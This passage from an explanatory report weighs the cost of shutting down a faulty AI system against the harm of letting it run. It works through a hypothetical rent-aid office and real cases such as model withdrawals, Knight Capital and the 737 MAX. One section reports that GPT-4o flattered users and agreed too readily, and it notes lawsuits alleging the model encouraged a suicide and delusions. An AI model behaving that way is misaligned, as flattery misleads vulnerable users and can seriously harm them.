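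The different time spans may explain part of the contradiction. A beginner who can no longer ask ChatGPT might write simple code unaided for two days but get stuck on harder problems in the third week. The studies also used different samples, so this explanation is uncertain. Both could underestimate the effect of losing access completely, because Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. At the time of the ban, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it. An organisation that has since handed whole tasks to AI agents could lose much more than 6 per cent.

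Outages provide more recent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 disruptions at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 709 were at the 17 providers of foundation models and lasted between one hour and one day. Wu compared the timing of these 709 disruptions with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records when a trader publishes a new trading program and when that program trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders who published a new program fell to about two thirds of normal. It was equally low two days later and rebounded on the third day.

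The programs that were already running traded as usual throughout. They act within milliseconds, while a request to a large AI model takes seconds, so they cannot use one during a trade. The blockchain does not record who uses which AI service, so Wu has to infer the connection from the timing. Technical trouble on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation, because the publication of other kinds of programs did not change during the same disruptions.

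The AI system's place in the workflow therefore matters for a business impact analysis. If staff use it to prepare something, a short outage mostly delays that work, and they catch up later. If each case has to pass through it, as with the rent-aid system, an outage stops the process. Rent-aid applicants cannot turn to a virtual private network or another city's office, so the quick recoveries on GitHub and Ethereum are a poor guide to what they would lose.

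### Whether the fallback still works

The plan for caseworkers to take over depends on figures for their speed and accuracy. Those figures may date from before the AI system, when caseworkers decided applications every day. People may get worse at a task when they stop doing it, and the best-known evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

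The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four clinics in Poland that had introduced a program to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other differences. But the researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, and a change in the season or in the kind of patients could account for some of the fall.

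A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had a similar program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The last phase resembles a shutdown more closely than the Polish study does, because the Polish clinics kept the program in routine use. Doctors with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the program and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the program. Their rate without it was 36.3 per cent, but none of the gain remained after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

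A moderate loss of skill would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian results. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by an estimated 11 to 47 per cent. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. However, the studies count slightly different growths, and so few doctors took part that one or two could shift the result. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

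Working with AI can also make people better at a job. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it was down, apparently because they had learned from it. The assistant suggested answers but left the conversation to the staff, so they kept practising. The doctors also still did the examination themselves, whereas a caseworker whose applications go straight to an AI system gets no practice at all.

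The office should therefore measure its fallback again before relying on it. If its caseworkers now managed 600 applications a week instead of 700, the backlog would grow by 400, and a four-week stop would cost €480,000 instead of €390,000. If they also refused 6 per cent of eligible households instead of 3, the advantage of deciding by hand would shrink from 42 households a week to 24.

### Two withdrawals

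Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, it received a US government order against Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic apologised for the disruption and described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only a small group of users, who defended computer networks or ran infrastructure. Users of both models lost access that Friday evening with no chance to prepare.

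Nobody seems to have measured these costs, so most of what the public knows about them comes from warnings and complaints. Greenberg Traurig expected interruptions at companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, even if all their staff were American and the order was not aimed at them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called the withdrawal a warning to companies that run customer service on such models. After three days, about 100 security professionals published an open letter. They objected that the order took the best models away from the people who protect networks, while adversaries continued to build their own, according to Stan (2026) in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. Some signatories hold senior positions at security companies, which gives them both expertise and a commercial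 interest. They wrote so early that they could only predict the damage.

Anthropic argued against the order that other public models could find the same software flaws without any trick, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm. If that is right, defenders could also have used those models to find such flaws, and so lost little in that work. They may have missed Fable 5 for other work at which it was better. Anyone who estimates both the harm a shutdown prevents and the losses it causes has to make the same assumption about substitutes in both estimates.

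The shutdown did less harm than it could have because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, and because Fable 5 was back worldwide after 19 days. Customers had also used the model for only three days, so hardly anyone can have dismissed staff or abandoned an older program in that time. They would have had far more to lose if the order had come a year later.

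When an AI model is withdrawn, users can lose something they value even if their work isn't delayed. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from the ChatGPT menu. Users immediately received a more capable model and lost no working time, but many protested. Some had adapted their writing or daily routines to GPT-4o. Others had come to regard it as a friend or partner and described its disappearance as a bereavement. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had underestimated how much some people valued the model.

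There were serious reasons not to keep GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their son. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and OpenAI denied responsibility for the boy's death.

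OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The average loss across all users would be close to zero, but for a few the loss was severe. Those few may also have been most at risk from the model, since people who depend on a chatbot for company are more exposed when it flatters or misleads them. A business impact analysis should therefore record who bears the largest losses as well as the total. Notice helps such users more than a technically better replacement does, but a provider can give it only if the shutdown can safely wait.

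### Preparing a fallback in advance

Most of the costs described so far depend on what the organisation did before the shutdown. An office will lose less if it already keeps its forms for manual decisions up to date, lets every caseworker decide some applications by hand each month, and has an agreement with a neighbouring city for extra staff. The monthly cases also give it current figures for how quickly and accurately its staff work by hand. Practice matters because written procedures often fail. McCoy cites a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, in which nearly 40 per cent of organisations reported a major outage caused by human error within three years. In 85 per cent of those cases, staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure itself was wrong.

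Some work, such as checking millions of card payments for fraud, has to be done faster than people can do it. An older or weaker AI model can take over instead. Under a proposal known as safe fallback, AI providers would prepare for this with their customers. If a model became dangerous, the provider would redirect requests to an earlier model that it trusted more, using instructions already adapted to that model, and the customer would add human checks in the meantime. Both would have tested the switch beforehand. The older model would do the job less well, but it would keep the service going. However, it must not have the same fault as the model it replaces. Two versions trained on the same data may discriminate in the same way, and O'Brien and colleagues advise withdrawing earlier versions too where that is likely. Using a model from another supplier reduces this risk and also protects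 against an order aimed at one company.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to the people they serve to keep essential services going when an AI system stops. They would have to provide only a minimum service, defined by the rules for each sector, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping the water running. The authority that can order a shutdown would need its own plan, so that it does not depend on the systems it may have to stop. American rules on health data, electricity grids and banks already require plans for emergencies and recovery, but according to Perez none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

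Lawmakers have only partly addressed the costs of a shutdown. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez regards it as the first proposal to recognise that stopping an AI system has costs. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes three bills that members of the US Congress introduced between July and September 2026 to make AI systems easier to stop or control. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security should consider requiring. McEachran urges organisations to plan for the disruption.

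The obvious objection to a fallback is that it costs money every year and may never be needed. Organisations often introduce AI to save on staff, and a duty to keep those staff or pay for a second system would use up part of the saving. McCoy observes that the saving from cutting a position is immediate and easy to measure, while the loss of the employee's judgement may take months to appear.

The rent-aid office can estimate how much a fallback would be worth. Suppose an agreement with the neighbouring city gave it enough extra caseworkers to decide all 1,000 applications a week. No backlog would build up, so a four-week shutdown would cause €270,000 less harm from waiting. If the office expects one such shutdown in ten years, the agreement is worth up to €27,000 a year, minus a tenth of the cost of the extra caseworkers for those four weeks. On these figures, a team of five on permanent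 standby would not be worth it, because it would cost many times as much.

Even a cheap agreement might not get approval, because the €270,000 is harm to households and does not appear in the office's budget, which shows the agreement's yearly fee and, in a shutdown, the bill for extra staff. The best argument for a legal duty is that the people who would pay for the fallback are not the people who would suffer without it. This argument is weak where a pause does customers little harm or they can easily go elsewhere, as with most writing assistants. Perez limits the duty to hospitals, banks and utilities, and keeps their costs down by requiring a minimum service rather than a normal one. The rent-aid office is not on that list, although its applicants have nowhere else to go. For such an office, a minimum service could mean deciding applications first for households that already have an eviction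 date, which its caseworkers could do within their 700 a week.

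## How much harm the system does if left running

The rent-aid office has estimated what a full stop would cost. It also needs to estimate the harm the AI system will do if it keeps running until the provider has repaired it. The simplest way is to multiply four numbers:

people exposed per week × excess error rate × harm per error × weeks until the repair

The excess error rate is the system's error rate minus the fallback's. For a system that handles payments or trades, the first number would be the number of transactions instead of the number of people.

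| Factor | Value for the rent-aid office | Where the office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed per week | 600 eligible households | Its own records |
| Excess error rate | 10% − 3% = 7% | The audit, and a test of decisions by hand |
| Harm per error | €3,000 | Its own estimate, explained below |
| Weeks until the repair | 4, possibly 2 or 8 | The provider |

Seven per cent of 600 is again 42 households. At €3,000 each, the running system does €126,000 of excess harm a week. That comes to €252,000 over a two-week repair, €504,000 over four weeks and €1,008,000 over eight. The harm grows in proportion to the repair time, whereas the cost of a queue grows faster than that.

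The first factor should include only people the fault can harm. A refusal is wrong only if the household qualifies, so multiplying 7 per cent by all 1,000 applications, rather than the 600 from qualifying households, would give 70 excess refusals instead of 42.

The two error rates have to come from comparable cases. If the system normally gets the simple applications and caseworkers get the difficult ones, the caseworkers will look worse than they are. The office can avoid this by having both decide the same sample of applications. The sample also has to be large enough. If the audit covered only 200 eligible households and found 20 wrong refusals, the true rate could easily be between 7 and 15 per cent, even if the auditors judged every case correctly. The excess harm would then be between about €72,000 and €216,000 a week.

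Harm that a stop can no longer prevent, such as the wrong refusals before the audit, does not belong in this estimate.

### Why the fallback's own harm counts

Subtracting the fallback's errors can make the result negative, meaning that a stop would do more harm than the system does. For example, Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. For every 100 such crashes human drivers would have, Waymo's cars have 18. Switching off the whole fleet would prevent those 18 crashes, but there would be 100 if all the passengers went by ordinary car instead.

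On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company could show that it had stopped them from entering construction zones, which the department called an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem continued. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes another incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that there were no injuries or collisions. The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them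 in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

The figure of 82 per cent does not show that the department was wrong, because it covers all driving and the order covers only freeways. An invented breakdown shows how much an overall figure can hide:

| Injury crashes over the same distance | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
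|---|---|---|
| City streets | 97 | 12 |
| Freeways | 3 | 6 |
| All driving | 100 | 18 |

In this table, the driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall but twice as many on freeways. The real cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways too. To find out, the department would need injury crashes per freeway mile for both kinds of driver, and preferably how often each enters a closed construction zone.

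Crash statistics are also a poor measure of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. A car that enters a construction closure at freeway speed could kill several workers, and a few such entries without injury are weak evidence of how likely those deaths are. The workers gain nothing from the ride, so a lower risk for passengers does not compensate them.

A freeway ban has a different fallback from a full shutdown. Some passengers will switch to a human driver who takes the freeway, while others will stay in the driverless car and take a longer route through the city. The department would have to estimate the harm of both. Its order is easier to defend than a ban on the whole fleet would have been, because it left the cars on city streets, where most of the evidence in their favour probably comes from.

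### Putting a value on each error

The office reaches its figure of €3,000 by working out what happens to households after a wrong refusal. It could follow up old cases in which a court or a later review found that the household had been eligible. Suppose it finds this:

| What happens to the household | Out of 100 | Harm to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appeals and receives the aid about six weeks late | 60 | €900 | €54,000 |
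| It never receives the aid, and borrows money or moves somewhere cheaper | 30 | €2,200 | €66,000 |
| It loses its home | 10 | €18,000 | €180,000 |
| All households | 100 | €3,000 on average | €300,000 |

The €900 is six weeks at €150, the value the office already uses for a week of waiting. Both estimates should use the same value, because pricing the same hardship differently could skew the comparison. The €18,000 might consist of temporary housing, the move, lost wages and the cost of a new deposit. For harms that have no bill, such as distress or a child's change of school, the office could look at what courts award. It should be wary of asking what people would pay to avoid the harm, because that method gives a low value to the losses of poor households, who can't pay much.

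Almost none of these households lose close to the average of €3,000. Most lose far less, while a tenth lose six times as much and account for 60 per cent of the total. The same €504,000 could result from 5,040 households losing €100 each, which most people would consider a smaller problem. The office should therefore record the number of households affected alongside the money. Over four weeks, the system wrongly refuses 168 more households than caseworkers would, and about 17 of them lose their homes.

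The calculation also leaves out the unpaid aid because the city still has the money. This omission is odd from the household's point of view, since the law entitles it to that money. The table omits the discrimination too, which counts as damage under the Fraunhofer catalog. The office could add a sum for it but would have little basis for choosing one, so it would be more honest to describe the discrimination in a plain sentence in the record.

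### A list of questions from product recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge the danger of a faulty product whenever a company recalls a medicine, a food or a medical device. It does so with a procedure called a health hazard evaluation. A physician may carry it out alone, or the agency may convene a committee of physicians, engineers and other scientists, as the FDA's *Health Hazard Evaluations (HHEs) and Health Risk Assessments (HRAs)* explains. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) lists six factors for them to consider. With small changes, the factors also work for an AI system:

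| What the FDA considers | The same question about an AI system | The rent-aid office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disease or injury that has already occurred | What harm has the system done, and what shows that the system caused it? | The refusals the audit found, with their case files |
| Existing conditions that could add to the danger | What makes an error worse for some people? | Debts, no savings, an eviction date already set |
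| The danger to different groups, above all those at greatest risk | Who is exposed, and who among them is most vulnerable? | One group of the population, and households with nobody to help them appeal |
| How serious the harm would be | What is the worst that an error can lead to? | Loss of the home |
| How likely the harm is | How many errors have occurred, compared with how often people use the system? | 60 wrong refusals among 600 eligible households a week |
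| Immediate and long-range consequences | What happens at once, and what happens later? | Unpaid rent at first, then debts and a court record |

The FDA's *Health Hazard Evaluation or Health Risk Assessment* (2007), an older form for medical devices, divides the likelihood of harm into three estimates: how many devices have the defect, how many of those will fail, and how many failures will injure someone. In the office's case, 600 eligible households apply each week, the system wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those refused lose their homes, which makes six households a week. Each estimate can be checked separately, which helps when someone disputes the result.

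On the same form, the evaluator rates severity and probability twice, once for everyone who uses the device and once for the people at greatest risk. The evaluator can also tick a box to indicate that the available data do not allow an assessment. Organisations that estimate the harm of an AI system should have the same option, because a guess entered in a spreadsheet looks as precise as a measurement.

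The FDA's manual has a separate page for the consequences of removing a product. At the recall coordinator's request, medical staff assess whether a recall would seriously disrupt treatment and which alternatives exist. The manual says this assessment "should not impact on the health hazard" and serves only to warn of shortages. The separation is useful because people who know how damaging a stop would be may be tempted to find less harm in the product. The rent-aid office could have one person estimate the harm of leaving the system running and another the consequences of stopping it, and combine the two only once both are done.

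The committee normally has two working days to complete the evaluation, or five if the product is no longer in distribution. When new data keep arriving, it meets at least every two weeks to review its judgement. The office could do the same during the repair, as caseworkers and the provider learn more about which households the system refuses.

Two differences limit the comparison. The FDA rates only the danger of the faulty product, so anyone who uses its questions for an AI system still has to subtract the harm the fallback would cause. The FDA also assigns a class rather than estimating the amount of harm. Class I, the most serious, means a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm. The regulation on compulsory device recalls defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. But Beverly Lorell, a physician who advises at the law firm King & Spalding,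 points out in *Medical Device Recalls* that the FDA does not rely on that definition when it classifies recalls.

In a 2016 interview with MedTech Intelligence, Lorell said the agency had not made clear what it meant by a reasonable probability. Lorell also criticised some companies for multiplying the probabilities of separate events into a single figure, which looked definitive but could rest on wrong assumptions about how people use a device. Lorell advised companies not to assume that doctors and nurses would find ways around a defect before it hurt a patient. The €3,000 figure rests on a similar assumption, that 60 out of 100 wrongly refused households will appeal and win.

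### Faults that people notice late, and repairs that fail

The last factor in the product, the weeks until the repair, assumes that someone has found the fault and that the first repair will work. Neither assumption held at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The program that failed was conventional software, but it acted without human approval and much faster than people could follow, as an AI agent may. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

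In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the setting that had once activated it. The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code on the eighth server, and it kept trading long after it had filled them.

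The program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares that it had never meant to buy or sell, and lost over $460 million on them, which is more than $10 million a minute and over $2 million per customer order. An earlier estimate of the harm per error, based on the size of an ordinary customer order, would have been far too low, because one error could repeat without limit.

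Knight could have noticed the fault earlier. From about 8:01 that morning, with the market due to open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old code by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Just after the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop orders.

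Knight's technicians made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They looked for the fault while the program was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused the old code to run on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to Knight's customers, who might have had to wait or use another broker. The SEC does not estimate that cost, but for a few hours it would almost certainly have been far less than the $10 million a minute Knight was losing.

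The $460 million also covers only Knight's own loss. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and prices moved by over 10 per cent, so other investors gained or lost by trading at distorted prices. An estimate based on the operator's accounts would leave out those gains and losses.

Late discovery can matter more than a slow repair in slower systems as well. Suppose the rent-aid office audits its system once a year. A fault that starts at a random time will run for an average of 26 weeks before an audit finds it, then for four more until it is repaired. At €126,000 a week, the average harm is €3.78 million. With an audit every three months, it falls to about €1.3 million. Stopping the system once the fault is found can prevent only the €504,000 of harm from the four weeks of repair. An organisation planning for a shutdown in advance should therefore include the time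 needed to notice a fault, while one that has already found the fault should count only the harm still to come.

Complaints are a poor substitute for audits. The FDA's forms include a question about whether users can easily recognise the failure, and for many AI systems the answer is no. A household that is refused usually can't tell whether the decision was wrong, and may not know that similar households were refused too. O'Brien and colleagues add that some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or organisations, and that others take time to develop.

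### Harm that is permanent or builds up

The product counts every €3,000 loss the same, but the office can reverse only some of these losses. If a household receives its aid six weeks late, the office can compensate it for the late fees. A family that has lost its home may get money later, but by then somebody else lives in the flat. The FDA's severity scale separates harm that passes without treatment from harm that needs treatment to prevent permanent damage, and both from permanent damage and death. The second category helps the office identify households for which quick action still helps. If the office finds a refused household facing eviction next week, it can pay the landlord before the harm becomes permanent.

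The product also assumes that weekly harm stays constant, which is wrong if more people start using the system during the repair. If applications and wrong refusals both grew by 10 per cent a week, the harm would be about €585,000 over four weeks instead of €504,000, and about €1.44 million over eight weeks instead of €1.01 million.

Harm can also build up for the same people. If a household applies again next month, the same system may wrongly refuse it a second time, when it already has debts from the first refusal. The system's output can also spread. Other offices may copy a refusal into their files, and if the provider later trains a new version on past decisions, that version will learn the old mistakes.

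Some of this growth is hard to see in the figures. If people in a neighbourhood hear that applying is pointless, fewer eligible households will apply. The system then makes fewer wrong refusals, so the estimate of harm falls even though more families go without aid. The office should therefore look at the refusal rate and also compare the number of applications from the affected group with earlier years.

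### Rare but very large losses

For some systems, almost all of the expected harm comes from an event that will probably not happen before the repair is finished. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. It had a new control program called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots the procedure for regaining control. Boeing began working on a software change while the fleet kept flying.

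On 3 December the FAA completed an estimate of the remaining risk. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, it showed that without a change to MCAS there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of the fleet, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate rested on these assumptions:

- The fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft.
- One flight crew in 100 would fail to react correctly when MCAS pushed the nose down.
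- A crash would kill everyone on board, and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The FAA expected Boeing to have the new software ready by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, and three days later the FAA grounded the fleet. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA's figure of fifteen crashes in 30 years, or one every two years, applies to the full fleet of 4,800, but by March 2019 Boeing had delivered only 387. At the same risk per aircraft, 387 aircraft would have one crash in about 25 years, and the chance of a crash in the seven or eight months before the repair would be between 2 and 3 per cent. With nearly 200 deaths per crash, the expected loss would be about five lives. This calculation is rough, and because the fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800, the FAA's figures may imply a somewhat higher risk per aircraft.

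A small estimate of this kind may explain why officials thought the fleet could fly until the repair. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the decision at a congressional hearing. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed its November order was sufficient. Dickson also said the estimate was meant to determine how soon Boeing had to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis matched the FAA's conclusions.

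The estimate's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator, although FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of fault within four. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and it considers the one-in-100 figure far too optimistic. If ten crews in 100 failed, the expected number of crashes would be ten times as high, and the chance of a crash before the repair would be between a fifth and a quarter. The simulator test and the second crash together make the FAA's assumption hard to believe, although the crash alone does not prove that the failure rate was as high as ten in 100.

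Exposure was also growing, because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months between the crashes. Even someone who accepted the risk of the existing fleet could have considered a partial stop by pausing deliveries. Most of the estimated risk was also excess harm, meaning harm that grounding the fleet would have avoided, because MCAS was new to the MAX and most passengers on grounded flights could have travelled on aircraft without it.

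After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA repeated its analysis. It told FlightGlobal that a new estimate, completed on 12 March, supported the decision to ground the fleet the next day. The software had not changed since December, but the agency now had evidence from a second crash, which had happened even though its warning to pilots was in force.

When most of the harm lies in a rare event, an average such as five expected deaths is a poor basis for a decision on its own. Whoever makes the estimate should also state the size of the worst case, its probability before the repair, and the assumption that affects the result most. They should then repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value for that assumption. The FAA's estimate depended most on the assumption that people would catch the machine's error in time.

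The rent-aid office relies on people in the same way when it assumes that 60 out of 100 wrongly refused households will appeal and win. If only 30 did, and 20 instead of 10 lost their homes, the average harm would rise from €3,000 to €4,970. The running system would then do about €209,000 of excess harm a week instead of €126,000.

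## Comparing the two sides

An organisation that has estimated both sides can compare them with one inequality. It should stop the system if

p × h × T > C(T)

Here p is the probability that the fault is real, h is the excess harm per week, T is the number of weeks until the repair, and C(T) is the cost of stopping the system for that long. The left side is the harm the organisation can expect to prevent by stopping the system, and the right side is the cost of doing so. Money already spent on the system belongs on neither side, because the organisation cannot recover it by stopping or by continuing.

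For the rent-aid office, h is €126,000 and C(T) is 13,500 × T(T + 1) + 30,000 × T.

### Break-even points

Suppose for a moment that the office is certain the audit is right, so that p is 1. Dividing both sides by T gives

126,000 > 13,500 × (T + 1) + 30,000

This is true as long as T is below about 6.1. A full stop therefore costs less than continuing if the repair takes less than about six weeks, and more if it takes longer, because the cost of the queue grows faster than the harm.

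The office is not certain that the audit is right about the fault. A four-week stop costs €390,000 and would prevent €504,000 of harm if the fault is real, so the break-even probability is €390,000 divided by €504,000, or about 0.77. If the office thinks the audit is less likely than that to be right, the stop costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

A shorter stop can be justified with less evidence. The office could switch the system off for one week while someone checks the audit. That costs €57,000 and prevents €126,000 of harm if the fault is real, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above about 0.45. This lower threshold applies only if the office restarts the system or moves to a cheaper measure after that week. If it extended the stop instead, each further week would cost more because of the households already in the queue.

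The probability is usually the hardest input to estimate. The auditors may have misjudged some cases, or picked an unusual sample, and the office has no records it could use to calculate how likely that is. A break-even point makes the question easier, because the office only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.77, not whether it is 0.55 or 0.65.

### The measure in between

The office also has the option of having caseworkers check every refusal before it takes effect. Suppose that checking all 460 refusals costs €15,000 a week in overtime. Suppose also that the checks bring wrongful refusals down to the rate at which caseworkers make them when deciding by hand, from 60 a week to 18. The checks then prevent the whole excess harm, and nobody has to wait in a queue. If the audit is right, the three options cost:

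| Time until the repair | No change | Full stop | Staff check of every refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | €252,000 | €141,000 | €30,000 |
| 4 weeks | €504,000 | €390,000 | €60,000 |
| 8 weeks | €1,008,000 | €1,212,000 | €120,000 |

The checks are much cheaper than either extreme for every repair time. They are worth their cost when p is above 15,000 / 126,000, or about 0.12. This threshold is the same for any repair time because both the cost of the checks and the harm they prevent are proportional to repair time.

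If the office put p at 0.6 and asked only whether to stop the system, it would compare an expected harm of about €302,000 with a shutdown cost of €390,000 and let the system run. The arithmetic would be correct, but the comparison would leave out the checks, which would cost a fifth as much as letting the system run.

With more than two options, the office can calculate the same sum for each one and choose the smallest:

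cost of the measure + p × share of the excess harm that remains × h × T

A full stop costs C(T) and removes all the excess harm, while leaving the system unchanged costs nothing and removes none of it. Most partial stops fall between these two.

The result depends on how well the checks are assumed to work. The assumption may be too cautious, because if caseworkers judged each case independently, a household would lose its aid only when the system and a caseworker both made a mistake, which would happen to fewer than 18 households a week. It may also be too hopeful, because a caseworker who sees that the system has refused an application may be inclined to agree. If the checks removed only half the excess harm, they would be worthwhile only above a probability of 0.24, instead of 0.12. To be cheaper than a four-week full stop when the audit is right, they have to remove about 35 per cent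 of the excess harm, which means preserving aid for at least 15 of the 42 households a week. The office can test the assumption by hiding the system's decisions from the caseworkers and counting how many refusals they overturn.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Each input is an estimate, so a comparison based on one value for each can look more certain than it is. The simplest test is to change one input at a time to another plausible value and see whether the decision changes:

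| What changes | Longest repair for which a full stop is cheaper | Probability above which a four-week full stop pays | Probability above which staff checks pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 weeks | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| The system wrongly refuses 7% of eligible households instead of 10% | 2.1 weeks | never pays | 0.21 |
| The system wrongly refuses 15% | 12.8 weeks | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| A week of waiting harms a household by €300 instead of €150 | 2.6 weeks | never pays | 0.12 |
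| Caseworkers decide 600 applications a week instead of 700 | 4.3 weeks | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The better choice between a full stop and no change switches several times, each time at a value the office could not rule out. Staff checks remain the best choice in every row. The office does not need a larger audit before it acts, since even the lowest error rate consistent with the first audit would justify the checks. If checks were impossible, a better estimate of the error rate would be worth paying for.

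The repair could take two, four or eight weeks, so the office should also compare averages. Using the odds it has already assigned to these times, a full stop costs about €533,000 on average and prevents €567,000 of harm if the fault is real, which raises the break-even probability from 0.77 to 0.94. Clearing the backlog after a four-week stop could add €108,000 to the cost, which would cancel nearly all the advantage of stopping.

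These tests change one estimate at a time, but several estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Tired caseworkers, for example, decide fewer applications and make more mistakes. The office should therefore test each option with at least one combination of pessimistic estimates. It should also write down what evidence would reverse its decision. For the staff checks, that would be evidence that caseworkers overturn hardly any refusals, or that the system's approvals are also faulty.

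### Buying time to learn

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease. They can do nothing, treat the patient at once, or order a test that has its own cost and risk. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the patient's probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and otherwise test and base treatment on the result.

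The office can calculate both thresholds. Suppose that it could not have refusals checked, and that a second audit would cost €20,000, take a week and settle the question. If the system kept running during that week and the audit confirmed the fault, the office would suffer one week of harm and then a three-week stop, or €126,000 plus €252,000. The expected cost of auditing first is therefore

20,000 + p × 378,000

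This is less than the expected harm of carrying on for four weeks if p is above about 0.16, and less than the cost of stopping at once if p is below about 0.98. Between those values, the office should find out more before committing to a long stop. Under the simple rule, it would have stopped for four weeks at a probability of 0.85, because that rule does not account for anything the office could learn along the way.

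A cheap partial measure makes a second audit less valuable. With the checks in place and p at 0.6, a conclusive answer after one week would let the office end the checks early if the first audit was wrong. That would save €45,000 with a probability of 0.4, or €18,000 on average, which is less than the second audit costs.

The checks also provide much of the same information at no extra cost. If the first audit is right, caseworkers should overturn about 42 of the 460 refusals each week. If the system is no worse than the caseworkers, they should overturn far fewer. After two weeks the office would have a much better estimate of p, and the checks would have protected the households in the meantime.

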